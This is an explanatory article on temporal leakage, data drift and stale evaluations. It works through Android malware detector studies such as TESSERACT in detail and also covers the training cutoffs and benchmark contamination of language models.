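# Temporal drift, time-aware splits and stale evaluations, from malware detection to frontier model benchmarks

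## How time enters the test of a learned system

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam, and a malware detector learns from programs that analysts have labelled harmful or harmless. Before anyone relies on such a system, its developers test it on examples it was not trained on and treat the score as a forecast of how well it will work in use. That forecast can be wrong if the system learned from material newer than the test, if the world has changed since the developers gathered their examples, or if the result is so old that it describes a system nobody uses any more. Security researchers ran into these problems in the 2010s with Android malware detectors. The problems have since recurred in a different form with the large language models behind chatbots and coding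 agents.

### Training sets, test sets and random splits

A system learns from examples called its training set. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library, gives the standard reason for not also testing the system on those examples: a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score but be useless on anything new. To guard against this failure, called overfitting, practitioners set aside part of the data as a test set before training starts.

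Researchers most often choose the test set at random. With 10,000 labelled apps, a researcher might draw 7,000 for training and keep 3,000 for the test. One draw can be lucky, so many studies use k-fold cross-validation. The researcher splits the data at random into k equal parts, often ten, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. The reported score is the average of the k results.

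Both methods assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same unchanging source and no example carries information about another. If that holds, old and new examples are interchangeable, and it makes no difference which ones end up in the test. TSCV's *Time Series Cross-Validation*, the documentation of an add-on to scikit-learn, warns that splits that work well on i.i.d. data can go wrong when the data depend on time. App data do depend on time, because an app from 2016 can call operating system functions that did not exist in 2014, and malware authors rewrite their programs to evade detectors that have learned to catch the old ones.

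When a year of apps is split into ten random folds, a detector tested on an app from March has already learned from about nine-tenths of the apps from April to December. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a review of 151 works, concludes that such a test can show whether a model separates the classes in the data at hand, but not whether it will work next month. For that, a researcher needs a time-aware split, in which every training item is older than every test item. The data must also cover a long enough period because, as Le notes, data collected at a single moment cannot show change, however one divides it.

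### Precision, recall and F1

Malware studies usually report an F1 score, which takes a little arithmetic to read. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware. The detector raises 98 alarms; 80 of them are right and 18 fall on harmless apps. It misses the other 20 malicious apps. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 80/98, or about 0.82. Recall, the share of targets that the detector found, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

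F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.816 × 0.80) / (0.816 + 0.80) ≈ 0.81

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two numbers. A detector that flagged all 1,000 apps would have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be easier to explain and is 96.2% in this example. But a program that declared every app harmless would reach 90% without catching anything, so Le advises against using accuracy wherever attacks are rare.

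F1 has its own weakness in comparisons over time, because it changes with the share of malware in the test set. If only 10 of the 1,000 apps are malware, the same detector, still catching 80% of malware and wrongly flagging 2% of harmless apps, catches 8 and raises about 20 false alarms. Precision drops to about 0.29 and F1 to about 0.42, although the detector is as good as before. A researcher who compares F1 from month to month therefore has to hold the share of malware steady, because otherwise a falling score may reflect only a change in that share.

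### How a language model differs

A malware researcher can choose the training set, look up the date of every app in it and retrain the detector on any period the experiment needs. An outsider who tests a large language model can seldom do any of this. The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 puts the text alone at more than ten trillion tokens, or word fragments. The sources include web crawls, licensed data, conversations that users allowed the company to use, and text that other models generated. The developer then post-trains the model, fine-tuning it on chosen examples and feedback so that it behaves as an assistant. Anthropic describes the same sequence for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.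 Most testers reach the finished model only through a hosted service, sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back.

A frontier model has a training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contain nothing. This date takes the place of the one that separates training data from test data in a malware study. Testers cannot choose the model's training data, so they build a post-cutoff holdout, a set of test items first published after the cutoff. The method depends on an accurate cutoff date, and the available dates are approximate.

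Anthropic's product page for Claude Opus 5 gives May 2026 as the training data cutoff, but the company's training summary for the model mentions data collected up to July 2026, the month of its release. Both statements may be true, since data collected in July can consist of older pages. Still, a tester who built a holdout from material published in June could not be sure that the model had never seen it.

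Some of the confusion arises because "cutoff" has more than one meaning. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff", which covers the wider range of data used in training. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are August 2025 and January 2026. Yet an Anthropic help page for customers says that the model's training data ends in August 2025. Anyone who relied on that page would treat test items from the next five months as unseen, although the model may have been trained on them.

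In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) also tried to measure models' cutoffs from outside, using monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on every version, and called the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, an open text collection, it fell around March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models predicted the 2019 versions best, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to the many old pages in new web crawls and to deduplication software that misses near-copies, which lets older versions pile up.

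An early effective cutoff does not guarantee, however, that a model hasn't seen later test items. The effective cutoff marks where the model's knowledge is densest, and a single page from 2023 is enough to reveal an answer. Anyone who wants an unseen test should therefore go by the newest item in the training data, even though the effective cutoff is the better guide to whether a model's tax advice is current.

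Asking the model for its knowledge cutoff doesn't help either. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models with time-sensitive factual questions, puts the end of GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge at September 2023. OpenAI's declared cutoff is July 2024, and the model's own answer is September 2021.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends a more cautious bound, the release date, because most developers do not change a model's weights (the numbers set by training) after release. Newer information can still reach the model through the system prompt, the block of instructions that a provider places before every conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from Claude's prompt about the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, with the remark that these events fall after the training-data cutoff. Search can bring in more new information than the prompt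 does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page states a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and lists web search among the model's tools. When search is on, a tester can infer very little from the cutoff about what the model can find out.

### Leakage, drift and staleness

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the supposed test date reaches the system before or during the test. In its simplest form, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) defines it, some training samples have later timestamps than samples in the test set. This inflates scores in malware detection because malware comes in families of close variants. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) points out that k-fold cross-validation will probably put at least one member of every family into the training set, so the detector can recognise test samples by their similarity to ones it has already seen.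 In real use, it also encounters families that are entirely new to it. Data preparation can cause leakage too. If a researcher selects features or rescales measurements using the whole collection before splitting it, the test items have already influenced the system.

Errors of this general kind are common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects 20 papers from 17 fields that report mistakes affecting 329 studies, and all 20 report leakage, temporal or otherwise. These figures give a minimum number of affected studies but not a rate, since the survey drew on papers by researchers who were looking for errors.

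Language models have a related problem called contamination, in which test items or close copies of them appear in the training data. If someone posted an exam question with its solution on a website in 2023, a model trained in 2025 may reproduce the solution without being able to work it out. The risk is greatest with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that developers use to compare their systems. Le advises treating a model's score on a public benchmark as an upper limit on its ability.

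Drift is change over time in the data a system encounters or in the correct answers, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake. For example, a detector trained on apps from 2014 encounters a kind of malware invented in 2016 and misses it. Pendlebury and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance time decay. Drift also affects a language model whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022, because the correct answer to an identically worded question has since changed.

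A stale evaluation is a result that people still rely on after the model, the test's validity or the conditions of use have changed. The test itself can become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that a considerable portion of the items in five widely used benchmarks of factual knowledge are out of date, so a model with newer knowledge can lose marks for a correct answer. Benchmarks also stop being informative when the best systems all score near the top, and a result can understate what a model can do once people find better prompts and tools for it.

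The tested model can change too, sometimes within days. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and on September 25 fixed a fault that had degraded their understanding of images. It advised customers who use image inputs to run their evaluations again, since an image test from September 23 would describe the models only as they were before the fix. The name "chat-latest" also moved to a new snapshot, meaning one fixed version of a model, in June, August and October, according to the same log. Testers can avoid this second problem by naming a fixed version, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* cautions that although the weights behind a name stay the same, the surrounding software, such as safety filters and the code that selects each word, may change and slightly alter the behaviour.

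A time-aware split can remove only leakage. It keeps future information out of the training set if the dates are right, no near-copy of a test item circulated earlier, and the researcher also prepares the data in chronological order. With a language model, the tester must also keep future information from entering through search or prompts.

A time-aware split reveals drift but does not remove it. With random folds, the detector trains on data from every period, so the score hides the decline. When the training data stop at a set date, the score falls closer to the performance a user would have experienced. Only retraining or some other change to the system restores performance. Testing on successive months shows how fast performance declines, and Pendlebury and colleagues summarize such a series as a single average, the Area Under Time.

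A time-aware split is less effective against staleness. Repeating the test on new items can show that an old score no longer holds, but a single test gives a result only for the time it was run. Unless someone repeats it, the result won't reflect later repairs to the hosted model or new ways of using it.

Score drops over time are harder to interpret for language models. When a model scores worse on items from after its training cutoff, it may have memorised the earlier items, it may lack facts that the later ones require, or the later ones may be harder. Telling these causes apart takes evidence beyond the items' dates.

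## Android malware classifiers tested in order of time

In the 2010s, several groups varied the dates of a malware detector's training data and kept the rest of the experiment fixed, so a drop in the score had few other explanations. The most thorough study was TESSERACT, which Pendlebury and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2019. Published papers were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android detectors, and the team wanted to know whether the problem was solved. They found that two well-known detectors scored only 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on one year's apps and tested on apps from the next two years.

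### Two earlier experiments

In *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications* (2014), Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues used about 200,000 apps that developers had packaged between August 2011 and August 2013. They sent every app to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, and counted it as malware if any product flagged it. They then split each app's code into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run together. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the 5,000 most informative blocks. A conference version, *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?*, followed in 2015.

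The team trained one detector on apps from a single month and another on a random sample of apps from the whole two years, with the same number of apps and the same share of malware. They then tested both month by month. The detector trained on the random sample kept its precision and recall between 0.5 and 0.85 throughout, while the single-month detector got considerably worse as the test months got further from its training month. The team found the same pattern when they started from other months.

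Averaged over the many runs, precision stayed near 0.8 while recall declined, so an old detector's alarms remained about as reliable, but it missed more and more malware. Allix and colleagues attribute this to lineages, groups of malware that share behaviour or code. A detector keeps recognising the lineages it has learned but misses those that appear later. They also ran the experiment backwards, training on a late month and testing on earlier ones, and performance again dropped as the gap in time grew. They conclude that newer data do not contain enough examples of most old malware.

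Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, observed that a program's label can depend on when it is scanned. An antivirus product may label a new program benign in March and malicious in November, after the vendor has analysed it. They studied 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, mostly for Windows, judging by the features they used. Among programs scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scans, and only 0.25% lost that many. A researcher who trains a detector on programs from 2012 with today's labels is therefore using information that nobody had in 2012.

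To measure the effect, the team retrained a detector every week and tested it on the following week's programs, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless programs. The detector caught 72% of malware when trained with only the labels available at the time, and 91% when trained with the final labels, although every training program was still older than every test program in both cases. Random cross-validation gave a detection rate about one percentage point higher.

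In this experiment, the dates of the labels mattered a great deal and the order of the programs hardly at all. Weekly retraining is probably part of the reason order mattered so little, because a detector retrained every week is tested on far fewer programs unlike those it was trained on than a detector left unchanged for two years.

### How common the mistake was

Allix and colleagues listed eight Android detectors published between 2012 and 2014 and found no sign that any of the developers had ordered their apps by date. In a broader review, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined 30 papers from the preceding decade of the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten kinds of mistake, and a third helped settle disagreements.

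Arp and colleagues found at least some data snooping, the use of information in training that would not be available in practice, in 73% of the 30 papers they reviewed. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, affected 90%. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults. The 73% is not a rate of temporal leakage alone, because their definition of data snooping also includes choosing features with the help of the test set and cleaning the data with knowledge that a user would lack. They picked the papers as representative examples rather than at random.

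The reviewers' sample of 30 papers included some of their own work. Arp had helped to build Drebin, an Android detector, and TESSERACT shares three authors with the review. The reviewers wrote to all 135 researchers who had worked on the 30 papers, and 49 replied. On average, 63% agreed with the findings, while 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

### The TESSERACT experiment

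Pendlebury and colleagues took their apps from AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg collection of more than 8.5 million apps. Extracting features from all of them could have taken three years on the team's machines, so they sampled 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016, 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious. They dated each app by a timestamp in its compiled code, although these timestamps can be wrong. Most months had more than 1,000 apps, but the last three had fewer.

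The team labeled an app harmless if no antivirus product at VirusTotal flagged it and malware if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of AndroZoo. An app store has to judge those apps too, and they are presumably among the hardest to classify, so excluding them may have made the detectors' scores slightly too high. Arp and colleagues later warned against removing examples with uncertain labels from a test set.

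Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. The team chose 10% overall and kept each month's share between 8% and 12% so that the monthly F1 scores stayed comparable.

They tested three published detectors:

- Drebin (2014) checks an app for the presence or absence of a very large number of features in its code and in its manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs. It separates the two classes with a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a flat boundary between them.
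- MaMaDroid (2017) records which Android functions call which others, turns the record into a table of transition probabilities, and passes it to a random forest.
- A neural network by Grosse and colleagues (2017) uses the same features as Drebin but learns its own internal representation of them.

The team first reproduced the published results. Their version of Drebin matched the original F1 of about 0.94 on the original data, so faulty reimplementations are unlikely to have caused the later low scores.

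For Drebin and MaMaDroid, they then varied both the dates and the share of malware. The table gives F1 scores for tests with the same share of malware in the training and test data.

| Division of the apps | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
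| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 10% malware, Drebin's score drops from 0.91 on random folds to 0.58 on a time-aware split, and MaMaDroid's drops from 0.83 to 0.32.

### Why the scores were too high

Random folds inflate the score partly by letting the detector train on malware from the same families as the test samples. Training on later apps also helps, since Drebin scores 0.76 in the backward test in the second row, well above 0.58, but it does better still when it has seen apps from every period.

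The mechanism is different in the third row, where the test malware is newer than the training malware but the harmless apps come from another period. This easily happens when a researcher combines an old malware collection with recent harmless apps from a store. Android gains and loses functions with each version. If all the malware predates a certain function, any app in the dataset that calls it must be harmless, and the detector can sort apps by age without learning anything about malicious behaviour. MaMaDroid combined sources from different periods in this way.

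*Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) tests this shortcut in an extreme form, with malware from 2010 to 2012 and harmless apps from 2018 to 2020. All the detectors scored above 0.98 in both accuracy and F1. The researchers used explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a verdict, and found that the detectors were relying on differences in age. The malware tended to contain features that Android later removed, while the harmless apps tended to contain features that Android had added since the malware's time.

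Detectors can also rely on where an app came from. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and it reached an F1 of 0.970. When the malware also came from Google's store, F1 fell to 0.886 and recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the problem.

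### How the share of malware hides decay

In the two right-hand columns of the table, testing in order of time seems to lower scores very little. MaMaDroid scores 0.97 with random folds and 0.96 in order of time. Its developers reported their best result, an F1 of up to 0.99, on data with 86% malware, close to the 90% in these columns.

Some arithmetic shows what is going on. The detector in the earlier worked example catches 80% of malware, wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps, and gets an F1 of 0.81 when 100 of 1,000 apps are malware. If 900 are malware, it catches 720 and raises only 2 false alarms. Precision is now 720/722, or 0.997, and

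F1 = 2 × (0.997 × 0.80) / (0.997 + 0.80) ≈ 0.89

The same detector scores 0.08 higher in the second test only because that test contains so few harmless apps for it to mistake for malware.

Suppose the detector ages and starts to flag 20% of harmless apps, ten times as many as before, while its recall stays at 80%. In the test with 10% malware, it raises 180 false alarms, so precision falls to 0.31 and F1 drops from 0.81 to 0.44. In the test with 90% malware, it raises 20, so precision is still 0.97 and F1 slips from 0.89 to 0.88. F1 in the second test would hardly change, even though a user would find the aged detector close to useless.

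A loss of recall is harder to hide. Even with perfect precision, F1 cannot exceed 2 × recall / (1 + recall), so a detector that catches a fifth of malware gets at most 0.33, however many malicious apps the test contains. Pendlebury and colleagues also trained the detectors on sets with 10% malware and tested them on sets with 90%. When the test apps were newer than the training apps, Drebin's F1 was 0.62 and MaMaDroid's was 0.33, so the decay was still clearly visible.

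The effect disappears only when malware dominates the training data too. A detector trained on nine malicious apps for every harmless one classifies doubtful cases as malicious. This raises recall but also produces many more false alarms, which hardly lower the score on a test with 90% malware. On a realistic test with 10% malware, the detectors trained this way scored 0.45 and 0.30.

A program that labeled every app malicious would have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.90 on the test set that is 90% malware, for an F1 of about 0.95. Drebin's F1 of 0.94 when tested in order of time is no better than that, and MaMaDroid's 0.96 is only slightly better.

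### Three rules for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these observations into three constraints on how a researcher may divide the data:

- The split must be time-aware: time(sᵢ) < time(sⱼ) for every app sᵢ in the training set and every app sⱼ in the test set.
- Within each test period, such as a month, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same window of time. The training data should meet this condition too, so that the detector does not pick up accidental differences between periods.
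- The share of malware in the test must be close to the estimated share in the setting where people will use the detector.

The first rule was already known from work by Allix, Miller and their colleagues. MaMaDroid's developers followed it when they tested their detector on newer malware, but their results were still too high because they broke the other two rules.

The third rule applies only to the test set. Researchers may put more malware into the training data if that improves the detector, but the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. That share depends on the setting. Malware is a minority among Android apps, while earlier measurements of program downloads to desktop computers found that most of the files were malicious.

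The rules do not restrict when the labels date from, which was the subject of Miller and colleagues' main finding. The TESSERACT team chose apps old enough for the antivirus verdicts to have settled. This makes the scoring more reliable, but it also means that the detectors trained on 2014 apps with labels from years later. Someone training a detector in January 2015 would have had worse labels, at least for the most recent months. Even the score of 0.58 may therefore be somewhat optimistic, though by how much is unclear.

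Researchers have only partly adopted the study's recommendations. In *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues counted 415 citations of the study by September 2024. Among the citing papers, 34 had removed temporal bias from their experiments, 17 had corrected the class ratio, and 27 had done both. Many of the other citations are in theses and surveys. The team that made the count includes the original authors.

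### Area Under Time and the changed ranking

A single F1 score for 2015 and 2016 conceals whether a detector failed at once or slowly. The team therefore computed F1 separately for each of the 24 test months and summarised the series as the Area Under Time:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

Here f is the performance measure, N is the number of test periods, and f(xₖ) is the score in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. For a detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the pairs average 0.8 and 0.6, so AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70. A perfect detector would get 1.

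AUT makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show how their scores change over time. A detector that scored 0.7 in all three months would also get 0.70, as would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9. A buyer who plans to replace the detector after a month would much prefer the one that starts at 0.9. In an extended study with 48 test months, Pendlebury and colleagues report almost equal AUT values of 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for a neural network, though scores still varied from period to period. AUT also gives the first and last periods half as much weight as the others, and it doesn't adjust for the number of apps in each month.

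The table gives each detector's 24-month AUT when malware made up 10% of both the training and test data. The last column shows F1 after the team adjusted the share of malware in the training data.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | F1 after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

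MaMaDroid ranked first of the three detectors by the best scores in their original papers. On random folds with a realistic share of malware, Drebin and the neural network scored about the same, and MaMaDroid scored lower. When the detectors were tested in order of time, the neural network did best overall, although Drebin beat it for the first few months. Because a time-aware split can lower some detectors' scores more than others, it can change which detector a buyer should pick.

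The three detectors have similar precision, and nearly all of the gap between them comes from recall, which fits what Allix and colleagues had seen in older apps. MaMaDroid raised only 274 false alarms in two years but missed 5,689 malicious apps. Pendlebury and colleagues suspect that the call patterns it relies on go out of date quickly. They also suggest that Drebin's linear boundary depends too heavily on a few features, while the neural network builds a more durable representation from the same features. They do not claim that neural networks age better in general.

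The neural network's lead over Drebin is less secure than it appears in the first column. To choose a better training mix, the team trained on the first eight months of 2014 with different shares of malware, tested each on the last four months, and kept the share with the best AUT among those with an error rate under 10%. They used no data from 2015 or 2016 to make the choice. The best share was 25% for Drebin and the neural network and 50% for MaMaDroid. With these shares, the neural network's lead over Drebin shrank from 0.06 to 0.03. Drebin reached 0.64 when trained on 50% malware, a mix the team had selected for high recall.

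MaMaDroid gained the most from this adjustment. The number of malicious apps it missed fell from 5,689 to 2,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed malicious app.

### What it costs to keep a detector current

An ageing detector can be retrained on new apps, but somebody has to label them. Allix and colleagues tried to avoid this work by having a detector label each month's apps and training the next detector on those labels. Malware that one detector missed was therefore not labelled as malware in the next one's training data. When they replaced the training data every month, precision held up but recall fell steadily. When they added the newly labelled apps to the old data, recall stayed near that of a detector that was never updated, while precision gradually declined.

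Pendlebury and colleagues compared remedies that use outside labels. In active learning, the detector selects a few apps for an expert to label. They used the most common method, uncertainty sampling, which picks the apps whose predicted probability of being malware is closest to one half. Each month they added these apps and their correct labels to the training data. The table shows the effect on AUT over the 24 test months, starting from training data with 10% malware.

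| Share of new apps labelled | Number of labels | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 1% of new apps raises Drebin's score from 0.577 to 0.708, more than half of the improvement from labelling all of them. Labelling 5% gives about 85% of that improvement, and labels beyond 25% add no measurable improvement. The 1% amounts to 709 labels, or roughly one a day. Labelling everything would take almost 100 a day, more than the 80 that the team cites as manageable for an average company.

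These results do not apply directly to a real app store. Stores receive thousands of new apps every day, so labelling 1% would require dozens of expert analyses a day, and the experiment cannot show whether the benefit depends on the share of apps labelled or on their number. The team also assumed that every label was correct and available within the month. Miller and colleagues simulated the effect of reviewers' mistakes. With 80 perfect reviews a day, detection rose from 72% to 89% at the same false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With reviewers who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless programs as malware, detection reached 82%.

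Uncertainty sampling may not be the best way to use a labelling budget. Miller and colleagues sent reviewers the most suspicious-looking programs that antivirus products had cleared, and automatically labelled those that their own detector classified with high confidence. With the same number of reviews and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this combination detected 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling.

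Another remedy is rejection, in which apps with low-confidence predictions are quarantined for a person to inspect. Rejection raised Drebin's AUT to 0.717, slightly above what 709 labels achieved, but it quarantined 10,283 apps, about one in seven, and the score covers only the apps that were classified. For MaMaDroid, rejection quarantined 3,595 apps and AUT fell from 0.317 to 0.280. With an adjusted training mix, rejection raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.527 to 0.683 but quarantined 24,390 apps, a third of the total.

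Drebin stays below its random-fold score of 0.91 even when every new app is labelled each month, because it still classifies each month's apps before they are labelled. The choice of detector can also matter more than the number of labels. With 10% malware in the training data, MaMaDroid scores 0.679 with all 71,988 labels, which is less than Drebin scores with 709 labels. Adjusting the training mix raises MaMaDroid's score with full labelling to 0.736, compared with 0.830 for Drebin.

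## Later malware studies and the limits of a time-aware split

Later studies support the main finding of 2019, that Android malware detectors score far lower on apps newer than their training data than on random folds, but not all of its details. The neural network's advantage disappeared in a longer test, and scores fell much less for Windows and PDF malware detectors than for Android ones. Two Android datasets that both follow the TESSERACT rules also gave very different scores for the same years. Even when the data is split correctly by date, the score can therefore depend on where the apps came from, which year the detector trained on and what the dates record.

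### Four test years instead of two

Pendlebury and colleagues repeated their experiment on 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018, of which 26,387 were malware. They again trained the detectors on apps from 2014, but the test period now covered 48 months. They dropped MaMaDroid, which had done poorly, and kept Drebin and the neural network. To save computing time, they used only the 10,000 most informative of more than two million features, after checking that this made little difference.

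On ten random folds, Drebin reached an F1 of 0.85 and the neural network 0.84. In order of time, their AUT values, which average the monthly F1 scores, were much lower:

| Test period | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 months | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The network leads only in 2016, the last year of the original study, so its lead in that study depended a good deal on when the test ended. Pendlebury and colleagues now conclude that the two detectors age about equally well without retraining. When the team added every month's apps and their labels to the training data, the network did slightly better, reaching 0.82 compared with Drebin's 0.79.

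The benefit of adjusting the share of malware in the training data also faded. Over the first 24 months, the adjustment raised Drebin's AUT from 0.61 to 0.64. Over all 48 months, AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, while false alarms increased from 3,201 to 12,053. The team recommends readjusting the share at regular intervals.

In 2019, taking malware and harmless apps from different periods inflated Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. In the larger dataset, the same mistake lowers it from 0.47 to 0.30 and hardly affects the neural network, which scores 0.36 with matching periods and 0.37 without. A likely explanation is that sorting apps by age, the shortcut behind the 2019 result, helps only if malware is the older class in both the training and test data. If the test malware were newer, the classifier would tend to label it harmless. Mismatched periods therefore make a score unreliable, and the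 mismatch alone doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

### Windows programs and PDF files

For Windows, Pendlebury and colleagues used EMBER, a public dataset with 255,499 harmless and 148,231 malicious programs from 2017 and 2018. They trained a detector made of decision trees on the first three months and tested it on programs from the other 21. Its AUT was 0.80, or 0.83 after they raised the share of malware in the training data from 25% to 50%. For PDF files, they used 14 weeks of data from 2012 that another group had gathered to test a detector called Hidost. After training on four weeks, the detector had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten, or 0.98 with an adjusted training mix.

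The team attributes the weaker drift to the slower development of Windows and the stable format of PDF files. That may well be right, but the Windows figures are hard to compare with the Android ones. More than a third of the EMBER programs are malicious, compared with a tenth of the Android apps, and a higher share of malware raises F1 even if the classifier is no better. EMBER also includes only malware that at least 40 antivirus products had flagged, which leaves out the doubtful cases. The score fell after January 2018 partly because EMBER's developers had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 data.

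Only about 6.5% of the PDF files are malicious, so the share of malware cannot explain that high score. Pendlebury and colleagues acknowledge that ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear. But Drebin's AUT on Android apps was only 0.75 in its first three test months, so the short test probably does not fully explain the score.

### A million apps from 2013 to 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the Android test to more than a decade. Their dataset holds 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, for which they found no valid entries. They trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test set with almost no time gap from the training data. They then tested the classifiers on two later periods.

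The table shows results for LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It had the highest F1 of the four methods on the first two tests and nearly matched the best on the third. The ± figures are standard deviations across years and repeated runs.

| Test data | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 ± 0.002 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
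| 2016 and 2017 | 0.595 ± 0.282 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.472 ± 0.273 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As in the older studies, the detector misses more and more malware but raises few false alarms. The decline is uneven, which the averages do not show. If repeated runs differed little, a two-year average of 0.595 with a standard deviation of 0.282 means that the detector scored somewhere near 0.87 in one year and 0.32 in the other. Haque and colleagues do report a sharp drop from 2016 to 2017. Scores then recovered in 2019–2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. A detector trained in 2014 thus did better on some apps from 2020 than on apps from 2017, so the number of years between training and test data does not reliably predict the score in any particular year.

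The mix of apps complicates these numbers. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal amounts of malware and harmless apps, so that detectors would meet a wide range of malware families. They ended up with about 37% malware because they could not find enough for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. Applying the error rates in the table to a test with a more realistic 10% malware gives an F1 of roughly 0.88 for the held-back months and 0.49 for 2018 to 2025, which is a smaller fall but still a steep one. (The second figure is slightly above the reported 0.472 because it starts from error rates averaged over eight years.)

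The two sharp drops also occur in years when malware was scarce, which lowers F1 by itself. But scarcity cannot be the main cause, because the detector missed a growing share of the malware, and that share does not depend on the mix of apps.

Haque and colleagues ran the same four methods on the older APIGraph dataset, training on 2012. LightGBM scored 0.86 on apps from 2013, 0.67 on 2014 and 0.68 on 2015 to 2018, so here the decline stopped after two years. They take this as evidence that LAMDA contains stronger drift and is the more realistic benchmark. But the people who assembled APIGraph may have chosen apps that are easier to tell apart.

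### Two datasets, one period, different scores

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) investigated that possibility in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. Several of them had also worked on TESSERACT. The study first appeared as *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, and the January 2026 version gives stricter advice on some points. The team compared APIGraph with Transcendent, a dataset with the same number of apps, period and labelling rule as the extended TESSERACT data. Both datasets meet the three TESSERACT constraints on time order, matching periods and a realistic share of malware.

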